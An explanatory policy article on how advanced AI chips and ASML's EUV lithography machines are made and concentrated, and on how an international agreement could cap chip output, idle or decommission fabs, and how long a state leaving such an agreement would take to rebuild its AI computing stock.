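# Limiting advanced chip production and controlling EUV lithography machines

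## How advanced chips are made and who controls the machines

Developers train and run frontier AI models on AI chips, specialised processors that work by the thousand in large data centres. A handful of factories can make them, and those factories rely on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. Several proposals for an international halt or slowdown of AI would therefore have states agree to cap the output of advanced chips, take some of the machines out of service, or close factories. Whether such an agreement would hold, and how much it would burden other chip users, depends largely on which steps a chip goes through, how long they take, and how many firms in how many countries can carry them out.

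Chip factories, called fabs, make chips on wafers, which are discs of silicon 300 mm across. Engineers measure a fab's capacity in wafer starts per month, the number of blank wafers that can enter production each month. They group manufacturing processes into generations, or nodes, with names such as "5 nm" and "3 nm". These names identify generations of technology, as Market Business News noted in *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*, and do not give the size of every feature on the chip. Leading-edge nodes, currently about 5 nm and below, are the newest generations and use ASML's extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines in volume production.

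### From blank wafer to data centre

Nvidia's B300 made up 63 percent of the AI chips the company sold in the last quarter of 2025, according to *Methodology*, the document behind the research group Epoch AI's estimates of AI chip components. Nvidia designs the chip but owns no fab, so it sends the design to TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry (a company that manufactures other firms' chips to order). Engineers then turn the design into a set of masks, plates that each carry the pattern for one exposure. Light spreads as it passes fine features and blurs the image, so the engineers compute a distorted pattern that will come out right on the wafer.

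The fab builds the chip in layers, and ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025 lists seven steps for each layer. The fab deposits a film of conducting, insulating or semiconducting material on the wafer, then coats it with photoresist, which reacts to light. A lithography machine projects the mask's pattern onto the resist. Baking and developing fix the pattern, and reactive gases etch away the excess material, leaving the circuit pattern. The fab may also bombard the wafer with ions to tune its electrical properties. Finally, it strips off the remaining resist and starts the next layer. ASML says the whole process takes hundreds of steps and up to six months, from silicon wafer to finished chip.

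Yield is the share of chips on a finished wafer that work. Epoch AI puts it at 50 to 85 percent for processor dies (the bare chips, before packaging) at advanced nodes, with larger dies at the lower end. The dies in AI chips are among the largest made. At these yields, a wafer with room for 60 dies produces 30 to 51 working ones. Two fabs that start the same number of wafers can therefore ship quite different numbers of chips, which matters for any treaty that limits production.

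Technicians next test the wafer and cut it into dies, which takes one to four weeks. A bare processor die is not useful for AI because it has far too little memory nearby to keep it supplied with data. Other companies supply that memory as high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor. The B300 carries 288 gigabytes of it, against 80 on Nvidia's older H100. Advanced packaging joins the processor and the memory. In TSMC's version, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), the processor dies and HBM stacks lie side by side on an interposer, a thin sheet of silicon wiring. Conventional packaging cannot fit the connections densely enough, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). The mature form of CoWoS succeeds 95 to 99 percent of the time. A failure is expensive because it wastes both a working die and working memory.

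Packaging, final assembly and testing take about eight weeks. Contract manufacturers then mount the chips on boards, build the boards into servers and ship the servers to a data centre.

The time a wafer spends in the fab is its cycle time. Neither ASML nor Epoch AI gives it directly, but their figures allow a rough estimate. ASML's six months cover the time to a finished chip, and Epoch AI assumes about ten weeks between a completed processor wafer and the sale of the AI chip. Subtracting the ten weeks leaves about four months in the fab at the long end. This estimate is crude because the two periods end at slightly different points, but it gives the right order of magnitude for a delay that affects every measure on production. If fabs stopped starting new wafers but finished the ones in process, AI chips would keep coming out for several months. A fab that restarted from blank wafers would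 also take several months to deliver any chips.

### What an EUV machine does

Lithography decides how small the features on a chip can be. The rule is the Rayleigh criterion:

CD = k₁ × λ / NA

CD, the critical dimension, is the smallest structure the machine can print. λ is the wavelength of the light. NA, the numerical aperture, describes how wide a cone of light the optics gather and focus. k₁ is a factor that engineers can lower by improving masks, illumination and processing. A chipmaker can print finer features by shortening the wavelength, increasing NA or lowering k₁.

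EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm, and standard EUV machines have a numerical aperture of 0.33. *The light behind the digital age*, by ZEISS, the German company that makes the optics, gives 13 nm as the smallest structure, which implies a process factor (k₁) of about 0.32. ASML also sells a newer "High-NA" model with a numerical aperture of 0.55, which would print structures of about 8 nm at the same k₁.

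The older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nm or longer. The most advanced of them, immersion scanners, keep a thin film of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the numerical aperture and recovers some of the resolution lost to the longer wavelength. To print finer features, a chipmaker can use multiple patterning, which splits the pattern of one layer across several masks and exposes the wafer several times. This adds masks and process steps and lowers yield. An EUV machine can often print the same layer in one exposure.

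Leading-edge fabs use both DUV and EUV machines. DUV machines print most layers in microchips, and chipmakers reserve EUV for the finest and most critical layers of the most advanced ones. A process designed around EUV cannot skip those layers, so a fab that lost its EUV machines would have to redesign the process before it could complete the same chips. Huawei's progress without EUV, described in Jacobs's *The Trump administration suspects an ASML chipmaking machine made it into China*, suggests that the lack of EUV is not an absolute barrier.

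Making the light is the hard part. A generator shoots droplets of molten tin through the source at 70 metres per second, according to ASML. The droplets are roughly 30 micrometres across, according to IEEE's *Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography*. A weak laser pulse flattens each droplet, and a much stronger pulse then vaporises it into a plasma that gives off EUV light. The machine does this 50,000 times a second according to ASML, or 60,000 according to ZEISS.

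Air and glass both absorb EUV light, so the machine uses mirrors instead of lenses, and the light travels through a near-vacuum from source to wafer. ZEISS coats the mirrors with up to 100 alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon, each a few nanometres thick, so that the weak reflections from the layers add up. Each mirror still reflects at most 70 percent of the light. Ten reflections at that rate leave less than 3 percent, which partly explains why ASML keeps working on stronger light sources.

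A large collector mirror gathers the light from the plasma. The illumination system evens out the light and directs it onto the mask, which in an EUV machine is also reflective. The projection optics shrink the pattern and project it onto the wafer. The wafer stage moves the wafer from one position to the next until the pattern covers all of it. ASML's current standard model processes 220 wafers an hour, 37 percent more than its predecessor.

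ASML also sells upgrades that speed up machines already in fabs. Heise online's *EUV Lithography* reports that the company is working towards light sources of 1,000 watts and sees a path to 1,500. The number of EUV machines in a country is therefore only a rough guide to how many wafers it can print. An agreement that froze the number of machines but allowed upgrades would still let production capacity grow.

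### Who makes what, and where

| Stage | Makers | Main locations |
|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML alone | Netherlands |
| Optics for EUV machines | ZEISS alone | Germany |
| Leading-edge logic (processor) wafers | TSMC, about 90 percent; Samsung and Intel | Taiwan, South Korea, United States, Ireland |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, Taiwan, Japan |
| Advanced packaging for AI chips | TSMC for most of it; SPIL, Amkor and Intel take overflow | Taiwan |

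EUV machines are the tightest bottleneck in the chip supply chain. ASML planned to make about 65 standard EUV machines in 2026, up from 44 shipped in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). In the third quarter it sold 17 of them for €4.1 billion, or roughly €240 million each. ASML put the number of EUV machines in use at 314 in mid-2026. The company plans to raise capacity by 30 percent in 2027, but ASML (2026) still expects to fall short of customer demand in both 2027 and 2028. Any limit on EUV machines would therefore apply to a market where buyers are already waiting for every new machine.

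ASML depends on a supplier it cannot replace, ZEISS, which builds the optics for its lithography machines only at Oberkochen and Wetzlar in Germany. ZEISS's capacity limits how many machines ASML can produce, according to ASML's annual report, cited in Tom's Hardware's *Zeiss expands German site that caps ASML's EUV scanner output* (2026). ASML warns in the same report that if ZEISS stopped for a prolonged period, ASML "would effectively cease to be able to conduct our business." ASML is cutting the time it takes to build a machine from about 22 weeks to 15 or 16. ZEISS's work takes longer. Staff entered the first new building at Oberkochen in 2026, four years after the groundbreaking, and High-NA mirrors alone need months of machining. Another German firm, TRUMPF, supplies the lasers for the light source.

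The usual figure for TSMC's share of leading-edge logic is 90 percent. Epoch AI takes this figure from industry analysts but allows a range of 85 to 95 percent for 5 nm and below, because some analysts may have also counted the older 7 nm node. TrendForce's *AI Ignites Chip Arms Race for Advanced Capacity* (2026) describes Samsung and Intel as lagging at 3 nm. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC completed about 976,000 wafers at 3 nm and 5 nm in the last quarter of 2025, or about 325,000 a month. TSMC does not publish that number, so Epoch AI divides the company's revenue at each node by an assumed price per wafer. Its 3 nm counts for 2025 are 4 to 13 percent higher than those of SemiAnalysis, another firm that follows the industry.

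Since then TSMC has brought its 2 nm node into volume production. In the third quarter of 2026, that node supplied 8 percent of revenue, 3 nm 33 percent and 5 nm 28 percent, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high*. TSMC shipped 4.476 million wafers in total that quarter. According to Hardwareluxx's *Quartalszahlen bei TSMC* (2026), 2 nm and 3 nm together made up a fairly small part of them. Most of TSMC's wafers use older technology, which a limit on the newest nodes would not affect.

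The four largest US designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) took about 90 percent of the world's HBM in 2025 and 87 percent of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity, but only 10 to 12 percent of leading-edge logic wafers, a share that varies across Epoch AI's pages. The rest of those wafers went into phones, PCs, networking equipment and other products. Based on the 2025 figures, a limit on HBM or packaging would mostly affect AI, while a general limit on leading-edge wafers would mostly affect other products. Epoch AI expects AI's share of the newest nodes to grow as designs such as Nvidia's Rubin move to 3 nm.

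Packaging capacity can grow quickly, which makes it a less effective place to apply pressure. TSMC could package 13,000 to 16,000 CoWoS wafers a month at the end of 2023, and analysts expect 90,000 to 110,000 by the end of 2026, about a sevenfold increase in three years. A state that had lost its packaging plants but kept its fabs might be producing finished chips again fairly soon.

Advanced chip production is concentrated in Taiwan, where TSMC has most of its leading-edge fabs. TSMC also produces in Arizona, but 13 of the 20 fabs it now has under construction are in Taiwan. Samsung runs its EUV lines in South Korea and has built a further fab in Texas. Intel's EUV lines are in Oregon, Arizona and Ireland. Memory makers have also become large EUV customers. SK Hynix uses the machines in South Korea, and Micron uses them in Taiwan and Japan. A measure aimed at EUV machines would therefore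 affect AI chips through both the processor and the memory, and it would also affect the ordinary memory in phones and PCs.

ASML reports its sales by country for all types of machine together, so the distribution of EUV machines has to be inferred. In the third quarter of 2026, Taiwan accounted for 32 percent of equipment sales, South Korea for 31, China for 23 and the United States for 13. China's share includes no EUV machines because the Netherlands does not license their export there. Taiwan and South Korea together accounted for about four-fifths of sales outside China. One quarter of mixed sales is weak evidence of where the 314 EUV machines are, but it fits what the locations of chipmakers' fabs suggest. Together, the governments of Taiwan, South Korea, the United States, Japan, Ireland, the Netherlands and Germany have direct authority over nearly all of the machines, their maker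 and its main suppliers.

People who want an agreed halt to frontier AI look at manufacturing mainly because that list is so short. Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, argue in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) that because there are so few fabs, packaging plants, HBM makers and EUV suppliers, inspectors could follow every new AI chip from the fab onward, and states could halt production in the worst case. Of the eight proposals for AI agreements that they compare, six would track chip production and two would cap it. A draft treaty on the companion website to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would let production continue under monitoring because of the large benefits the chips might bring. Its drafters expect monitoring to have little effect on other products, since features such as large HBM distinguish AI chips from phone chips. They name a ban on all new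 AI chips as another approach if monitoring production and preventing smuggling prove infeasible. An agreement would need other rules for the millions of AI chips already in data centres. For new production, the mildest measure is an output cap, which lets fabs keep running but limits how many advanced wafers or AI chips they may make. Remote disable would use the reported ability of ASML or a chipmaker to stop an EUV machine from a distance. Idling stops a machine or a fab but keeps it able to restart. Decommissioning removes or destroys parts that a machine or fab needs to run. Closure shuts down the whole fab.

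## What rebuild time means and how to estimate it

A state that accepts any of these measures can later leave the agreement, and much of a measure's value depends on how long the state would then take to rebuild. Rebuild time is the time from a state's decision to leave an agreement until it regains a stated level of AI computing power. An estimate means little unless it specifies that level, because a government might want all the computing power it had when it signed, half of it, or only enough to train one frontier model. After the same measure, the same state can need five years to reach one of these levels and no time to reach another.

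Rebuild time starts at the decision to rebuild because a government can order machines, recruit engineers and prepare sites before anyone outside notices. Other governments can respond only once they find out, so their warning time is shorter than the rebuild time.

### Fab dates and training dates

Rebuild time is different from the time to a first working wafer, which ends when a new or restarted fab produces one wafer with working chips. That wafer shows that the process runs, but it carries a few dozen AI processor dies, without memory or packaging.

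The time to full fab output is longer and ends when the fab reaches its planned number of wafer starts at a normal yield. The state then has a steady supply of processor wafers, but it still needs HBM, packaging, servers and electricity, and it must keep producing until it has enough chips.

The time to a frontier training run can be far shorter than either, because training needs chips but not a fab. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* measures computing power in H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the peak speed of one Nvidia H100, about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists, for xAI's model Grok 4, took roughly 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Assuming a run achieves 30 percent of peak speed, 100,000 H100e would finish one of that size in a little over three months, and 700,000 in two weeks. A single data centre, Colossus 1 in Memphis, already held 100,000 H100e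 in September 2024, according to Epoch AI. Training runs for newer models may have been larger, but data on closed models is thin after early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

Developers need chips for experiments and for serving users, as well as for final training runs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100e for all of these uses at the end of 2025. That was roughly a tenth of the world's working AI chips by computing power. A state that lost every fab but kept a tenth of the world's chips could therefore immediately run an organisation as large as OpenAI was in 2025.

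### New production and the installed stock

Limits on fabs act on new production and leave the installed stock alone. A simple equation keeps the two apart:

S(next year) = (1 − d) × S + P

S is the stock of AI chips at the start of the year, d is the share of that stock that owners retire during the year, and P is the year's new output. S and P have to be in the same unit of computing power.

Suppose a state starts with a stock of 100, retires a fifth of it each year (d = 0.2) and adds 80 a year. After one year it has 0.8 × 100 + 80 = 160, and after two years 0.8 × 160 + 80 = 208. Suppose instead that an agreement caps output at 20 a year. The state retires 20 and adds 20, so the stock stays at 100 for as long as the cap holds. If output stops, the stock falls to 80 after one year and 64 after two.

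With constant output P, the stock moves towards P / d, the level at which additions and retirements balance. For an output of 80 and d = 0.2, that level is 400. The stock can therefore keep growing a lot after a cap freezes output at its current rate, which is easy to miss when negotiators speak of "freezing" production. If output stops entirely, the stock still takes about three years to halve at d = 0.2.

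Fab limits take so long to affect the existing stock of chips that a treaty meant to stop training has to deal with those chips directly. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that states locate existing AI chips, bring them together in monitored facilities and check what they are used for, and that they track new chips from production onward. The draft allows no cluster larger than 16 H100e outside monitored facilities. It also bans training runs larger than 10²⁴ operations, and a run of that size would take 16 H100s more than three years at 30 percent of peak speed.

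### What the published estimates give

Epoch AI estimates that companies had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, three times the total a year earlier. That implies output of about 13 million during 2025. Epoch AI also finds that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that pace, output in 2026 would be about 33 million. With d = 0.2, the equation gives a stock of 0.8 × 20 + 33, or roughly 50 million, at the end of 2026. The growth rate is consistent with Epoch AI's *AI chips*, which estimates that total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026.

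The table starts from that 50 million and applies the equation to four possible output paths. Stocks are in millions of H100e, and d = 0.2.

| Yearly output from 2027 | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2028 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 2.5-fold a year | 50 | 123 | 307 | keeps growing |
| Stays at 33 million | 50 | 73 | 92 | 167 |
| Capped at 10 million | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| None | 50 | 40 | 32 | 0 |

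An output cap would therefore have to cut production by about 70 percent from its 2026 level to hold the stock steady. Freezing production at the 2026 level would let the stock more than triple.

The bottom row assumes that production ends immediately. If fabs first finished the wafers in process, up to six months' worth of chips would still arrive, possibly more than 20 million H100e at the late-2026 rate of around 11 million a quarter. An agreement that let fabs finish these wafers would have as much effect as retiring chips a year or two later.

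How fast the stock would shrink depends on how long chips last, and the evidence on that is poor. Epoch AI puts the typical lifespan at three to six years, which corresponds to a d of about 0.33 to 0.17. With no new output, the stock would halve in 1.7 years if chips last three years and in 3.8 years if they last six. The cap that holds the stock steady is about 17 million a year with the three-year lifespan and about 8 million with the six-year one.

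Other estimates fall outside even that range. Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* reports that technical analyses converge on one to three years, and cites an unnamed Google architect who says that heat and electrical stress wear out a hard-worked chip in one or two years. But Google has eight-year-old TPUs, its own AI chips, running at full utilisation, according to Fortune (2025). Goedecke adds that the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired a server with A100s, which Nvidia introduced in 2020. He also cites a commenter on the forum Hacker News who reported that a university cluster had lost fewer than 20 percent of its chips in six years. Cloud companies have a financial interest in long lifetimes, because they can spread the cost of the chips over more years. Still, chips that remain in service after six or eight years are harder to dismiss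 than a prediction that they will fail.

Chip lifetimes would probably also lengthen under a halt. Owners replace many working chips because better ones have arrived. Princeton CITP notes, for example, that Nvidia's GB200 runs models four to five times faster than the H100. If no better chips were coming, owners would have good reason to keep the old ones until they broke. A halt would also lengthen a separate measure that Epoch AI tracks, the "frontier lifespan", which is the time from a chip's release to the last known top-ten model trained on it.

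Another weakness of the equation is that it retires the same share of the stock every year regardless of age, and today's stock is very young. Suppose every chip lasts exactly four years and production ends with 2026, when companies will have sold a total of about 53 million H100e. The stock would still be about 46 million at the end of 2028. It would then lose the 13 million sold in 2025 during 2029, and the remaining 33 million during 2030. A complete halt in production would therefore have almost no effect on the installed stock for two years, then eliminate it over the next two. The actual decline presumably lies somewhere between this pattern and the smooth decline in the table.

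Epoch AI reasonably leaves retirements out of its totals because they hardly matter while sales grow so fast. Once sales stop, only retirements change the stock, so the number of retirements would become one of the most important figures in the calculation.

The size of the stock is uncertain too. Epoch AI's 90 percent ranges for individual chips mostly span a factor of two, and its totals leave out smaller manufacturers. The totals also include chips that have been delivered but not yet installed. Of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million were in operation if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two. Uninstalled chips still matter for an agreement, because a state can install them later.

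Rebuild time also depends on the unit used to measure computing power. ixbt.com's *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) reports that, in Epoch AI's model, a GB300 has eight times the capacity of the older H200 for running AI agents, but a much smaller advantage in peak 8-bit operations. In the year when the world's computing power grew 2.6-fold, its capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold. Epoch AI's model is optimistic, since a GB300 reached only about half the predicted throughput in a test with Kimi K3. A state that wants to train large models would set a different target level, and get a different rebuild time, from one that wants to run millions of agents.

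An estimate for a single state has to use that state's own S and P, since chips may be made in one country and installed in another. According to Epoch AI, about 72 percent of AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including the chips China makes itself. The most advanced chips are mostly made in Taiwan. Closing fabs would therefore stop Taiwan's output but leave the large American stock untouched.

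China's chip stock shows that even the starting point is hard to estimate. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes two independent estimates of about 2.8 million H100e, one from counting the chips China could have obtained and the other from working back from the compute required for its AI models. The match is encouraging, but ChinaTalk claims accuracy only within an order of magnitude. The figure also includes chips abroad that Chinese companies use remotely, and other states could cut off that access if China left an agreement.

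### Steps that run side by side

A state can do several of the steps in rebuilding production at once, so adding up how long each one takes overstates the rebuild time.

Take an invented example. A new fab building takes 30 months, and replacement machines take 18 months to arrive. Once building and machines are both ready, the engineers need another 12 months to install the machines and qualify them, which means proving with test wafers that they make good chips reliably. If the state has lost only its machines, it needs 18 + 12 = 30 months. If it has lost only the building, it needs 30 + 12 = 42 months. If it has lost both, it still needs 42 months, because the new machines arrive while the builders are at work. In general:

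time to a qualified fab = the longer of (building, machines) + installation and qualification

Adding the delays for the two losses would have given 72 months. In this example, if an agreement closes the building, destroying the machines as well adds no further delay.

That result can change with the number of machines a state needs, because larger orders take longer to deliver. At the rate ASML planned for 2026, replacing every EUV machine now in use would take nearly five years. Replacing the machines would then take longer than rebuilding the fab, so destroying them would add time even if the building was also destroyed. Likewise, the date of the first finished chips depends on whichever of processor production, HBM production and packaging takes longest to restore.

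The rebuild time continues for a while after a fab is qualified. Suppose a state had a stock of 100 when its fabs closed, and it leaves the agreement two years later with 64. It has lost its building, so it needs 42 months for the fab and about six more to turn blank wafers into finished AI chips. By then, four years after it leaves, retirements have reduced the stock to about 26. If the fab delivers 80 a year from the start, the stock passes 100 a year later, so the rebuild time for a target of 100 is five years. For a target of 50 it is zero, because the state left with 64. Real fabs raise their output gradually, which would make the rebuild time for a target of 100 somewhat longer.

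### What shortens or lengthens an estimate

Several things could make a rebuild faster than estimated on paper, and how much each one helps depends on which step it shortens. Staff who stayed together can install and qualify machines faster. Every route in the example includes that step, so each month they save shortens the total by a month. Spare parts shorten the wait for machines, but this doesn't speed up the rebuild as long as the building takes longer than the machines to be ready.

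A government that treats rebuilding as a wartime emergency can build around the clock and start on several sites at once in case one fails. No amount of money would let it skip the months a wafer spends in the fab. AI systems might help with engineering, for instance by tracing the causes of low yield, and a state that kept its chips would have those systems from the first day. Any current estimate of the time they would save is a guess.

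Hidden chips shorten the rebuild time most directly because they don't have to be rebuilt. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. Court records and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 of them. Even those would be enough to repeat a training run of Grok 4's size in about five weeks, if they were in one place and well connected. Smuggled chips are probably scattered over many sites, which makes them much less useful for one large training run. Still, when the target level is low, uncertainty about hidden chips can matter more than uncertainty about fabs.

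Other factors lengthen rebuild time, and most of them grow as an agreement ages. Engineers who leave a closed fab take much unwritten knowledge with them, and after some years they will have retired or moved to other fields. Suppliers may stop making a product that no one is buying. If an agreement ended the market for EUV machines and ZEISS dispersed its optics specialists, a state would have to restore that supplier before it could order a machine. An estimate that holds one year into an agreement could be far too short after ten, so it should be given as a range for a stated target level and agreement age.

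### Whether fab policy is too slow to matter

Critics of chip policy often object that it works too slowly. Fabs take years to plan and build, so decisions about them shape the supply of chips over a decade. If AI becomes dangerous within two or three years, the chips that matter will already exist, and policy on fabs will make little difference.

This is largely right for policies that add capacity. A government that subsidises a new fab now will see few chips from it before the end of the decade. But removing capacity works within months, and the lost output soon adds up because the stock grows so quickly. In the table, the stock at the end of 2028 is 307 million H100e if growth continues and 32 million if output stops at the end of 2026, about a tenfold difference after two years. Growth may slow, and Epoch AI sees some signs of this, though they are not yet statistically significant.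 But even if output stayed at its 2026 level, the stock would be almost three times as large as under a halt. Newspaper projections imply similarly fast growth. In *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, Satariano, Mozur and colleagues put the world on pace for about 200 million AI chips by the end of 2028, ten times the number they gave for August 2026.

Slow construction also helps the case for fab measures. If a fab takes years to build, a state that gives one up will need years to replace it.

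The objection is much harder to answer for chips that already exist. A halt in production might not slow the leading developers at all in the first year or two. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic and OpenAI together used 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI's computing power was growing about fourfold a year. If both companies grew at that rate from a fifth of a fixed stock, they would be using all of it in a little over a year. In practice, shortages would slow them sooner because they would have to outbid every other user, but they could still grow considerably before then. Better algorithms would also let developers do more with the same chips, which is why Scher and colleagues propose restrictions on AI research.

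So the objection holds if existing chips are enough to build dangerous AI, or if dangerous AI arrives within about a year. In either case, only rules for existing chips could work in time. If dangerous AI needs several times more computing power than the world now has, limits on fabs would delay it, and their effect would show within one to three years. No one knows which of these is the case. Scher and colleagues set their training limits low because the scale at which training becomes dangerous is unknown.

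## Capping the output of advanced chips

Under an output cap, fabs keep their staff, machines and other customers. Based on estimates for late 2026, yearly production would have to fall to about 10 million H100e for the installed stock to stop growing. Inspectors cannot count H100e at a factory, so an agreement has to set the cap in wafers, chips, memory or some other unit. None of these units tracks computing power perfectly, and limits on some would hurt phone makers long before they slowed an AI developer.

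### Wafer starts

Fabs keep a record of every wafer they start, which makes wafers the easiest unit to count. The trouble is that AI chips need so few of them. Suppose a company wants one million AI chips with two large processor dies each, that 60 dies fit on a wafer, and that 70 percent of them work. The arithmetic is:

1,000,000 × 2 / (60 × 0.70) ≈ 48,000 wafers

Published values change the estimate only moderately. *A Comparison of the Cerebras Wafer-Scale Integration Technology with Nvidia GPU-based Systems* (2025) gives 72 H100 dies per wafer at TSMC's 5 nm node. With Epoch AI's yields of 50 to 85 percent, each wafer produces 36 to 61 working dies, and the million chips require 33,000 to 56,000 wafers. A large fab starting 100,000 wafers a month could process that many in 10 to 17 days. TSMC's 3 nm and 5 nm lines together, at about 325,000 wafers a month, would need three to five days.

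A million chips is a sizeable share of world supply. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) infers from Nvidia's sales that the world makes the equivalent of about 5 million Blackwell chips a year. Blackwell is the Nvidia generation that includes the B300, which has two large dies. At the rate in the example above, 5 million chips would take 240,000 wafers, or about three weeks of TSMC's leading-edge output. The true figure is probably higher, because the big AI designers' 10 to 12 percent share of leading-edge wafers is 390,000 to 470,000 wafers a year, which is still only about six weeks of output. The difference suggests lower yields or more silicon per chip than in the example.

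A general wafer cap has to be very low before it limits AI chip production. An H100 has one processor die, so making 10 million H100e a year as H100s, at 70 percent yield, would take about 200,000 wafers. That is 5 percent of what TSMC makes at 3 nm and 5 nm. Newer designs get more computing power from each wafer, so the cap would have to be lower still. If an agreement only halved leading-edge output, the remaining wafers could carry almost 100 million working H100 dies a year, three times the AI output estimated for 2026. HBM and packaging would run short first, so they would limit AI output rather than the wafer cap.

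Under a cap, AI companies would also outbid other customers for the remaining wafers, as they already do without one. According to The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines*, SemiAnalysis calls the smartphone industry the "release valve" because weak phone demand frees wafers that TSMC redirects to AI.

A cap on a single node would target AI chips more precisely. SemiAnalysis estimates that AI-related wafers make up just under 60 percent of TSMC's 3 nm output in 2026 and expects their share to reach 86 percent in 2027, because Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD are all moving their AI chips to that node. But lists of nodes go out of date. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* counts the 3 nm and 5 nm families as advanced, including the process Nvidia calls "4N". A treaty that copied this list would not cover TSMC's new 2 nm node or AI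 chips made at 7 nm.

Wafer caps also leave chipmakers free to get more computing power from each wafer. If yield rose from 50 to 85 percent, the same number of wafers would produce 70 percent more working chips. Moving a design to a denser node would add more computing power, and neither change would show up in a count of wafer starts.

### Chips, computing power and components

A cap on the number of finished AI chips would not restrict phone chips, but AI chips come in very different sizes. The Decoder reports that, by SemiAnalysis's calculation, a quarter of the 3 nm wafers now used for smartphones could instead make about 700,000 Nvidia Rubin processors or 1.5 million Google TPU v7s. Under such a cap, buyers would prefer the larger chips.

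Designers could then make them larger still. *Embodied Emissions of 2.5D and 3D Scaling in Chipletized GPUs* (2026) starts from a design inspired by AMD's MI300X and adds compute units and HBM to the same package, both side by side and in stacks. Assembly losses limit how far this can go. At the 99 percent success rate the paper assumes for each die, 82 percent of 20-die packages would come out intact. An extreme case is the WSE-3, a single processor made by the American company Cerebras that fills most of a wafer. It has the area of about 57 H100 dies but would use only one unit of a chip quota.

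Total computing power is closest to what an agreement is meant to limit, and it treats large and small chips alike. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent for numerical ceilings, similarly limited warships by displacement. But someone has to rate every chip, and the rating depends on the task. A ceiling in peak 8-bit operations, for example, would miss much of the GB300's advantage in running AI agents. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests defining high-performance chips by compute density, memory bandwidth or results on MLPerf, a standard set of AI benchmarks. An agreement could rate each design on several measures and apply the highest rating.

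High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a good proxy for AI chip output because almost all of it goes into AI chips. It also accounts for most of the spending on AI chip components. Epoch AI finds that memory's share rose from 52 to 63 percent between 2024 and 2025, while the share for processor dies stayed near 13 or 14 percent. The capacity of each HBM stack is growing, so a cap measured in gigabytes would stay effective longer than one measured in stacks. It would still not cover processors that work without HBM, such as the WSE-3, which keeps its memory on the processor itself. An HBM cap would help buyers of other memory by freeing wafer capacity, since HBM uses roughly three times as much per bit as standard memory.

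Packaging looks like an equally good place to set a cap, since most CoWoS capacity also goes to AI chips. But a cap defined in terms of CoWoS would miss competing methods such as Intel's EMIB. TrendForce reports that larger chips are also driving a shift to new forms of packaging. One of these, CoPoS, uses rectangular panels instead of round wafers, so a cap on the number of wafers packaged would not apply to it.

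All of these units except a general wafer count require a definition of an AI chip. Without one, a company could sell much the same processor as a gaming or workstation product. Scher and colleagues say that today's AI chips can be identified by their large amounts of HBM and specialised circuits for matrix multiplication, but they expect designs to change and leave the definition to an annex. Koopmanschap and Barten exclude consumer graphics chips and ordinary processors from their analysis, and leave open whether those could be used to break an agreement. A definition based on measured performance would be harder to get around than one based on the product's name or intended market.

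The most promising design is probably a production cap measured in computing power and cross-checked against counts of HBM, packages and wafers. An error in one count would then show up as a mismatch with the others.

### What the drafters propose

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that wants to prevent the premature development of superintelligence, published the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues in November 2025. Article VI, on chip production, would let factories keep making AI chips as long as inspectors can track each one through HBM and processor fabrication, testing, packaging and assembly to a declared data centre. Factories where inspectors can't do this would have to stop making AI chips until the agreement's technical body approved their arrangements.

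The article's last paragraph allows, but does not require, the Executive Council (initially the United States and China) to limit the total number of AI chips made each year. The limit should let owners replace ageing chips and expand modestly for approved uses, while preventing stockpiles that would help a state build superintelligence soon after leaving the agreement. The draft gives no number, but replacement alone would require the same 10 million or so H100e a year.

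The rules for chipmaking equipment are stricter than those for chips. Parties could sell each other AI chips with a presumption of approval. Equipment sales, even between parties, would need consensus in the Executive Council, which would assess the risk that the buyer might divert the equipment or withdraw from the agreement. Scher and colleagues reason that chips last only a few years, while the capacity to make them can supply a country for much longer. They worry especially about a country that joins, builds up a supply chain and then leaves. Chips may last longer than they assume, as Google's eight-year-old TPUs suggest, but their reasoning still holds because only a country with fabs can replace its chips.

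However, another paragraph of the draft lets parties freely trade equipment for non-AI advanced chips with each other, and the same EUV machine can print both AI processors and phone processors. The draft doesn't settle which rule applies to such a machine, so the annexes would have to. If the lenient rule applied, the strict one would be much weaker.

The draft's fallback is a ban on all new AI chips. Inspectors would still have to confirm that fabs had closed or were making only non-AI chips, but their job would be simpler. They would not have to count production against a quota, because any wafer of AI processors would be a violation.

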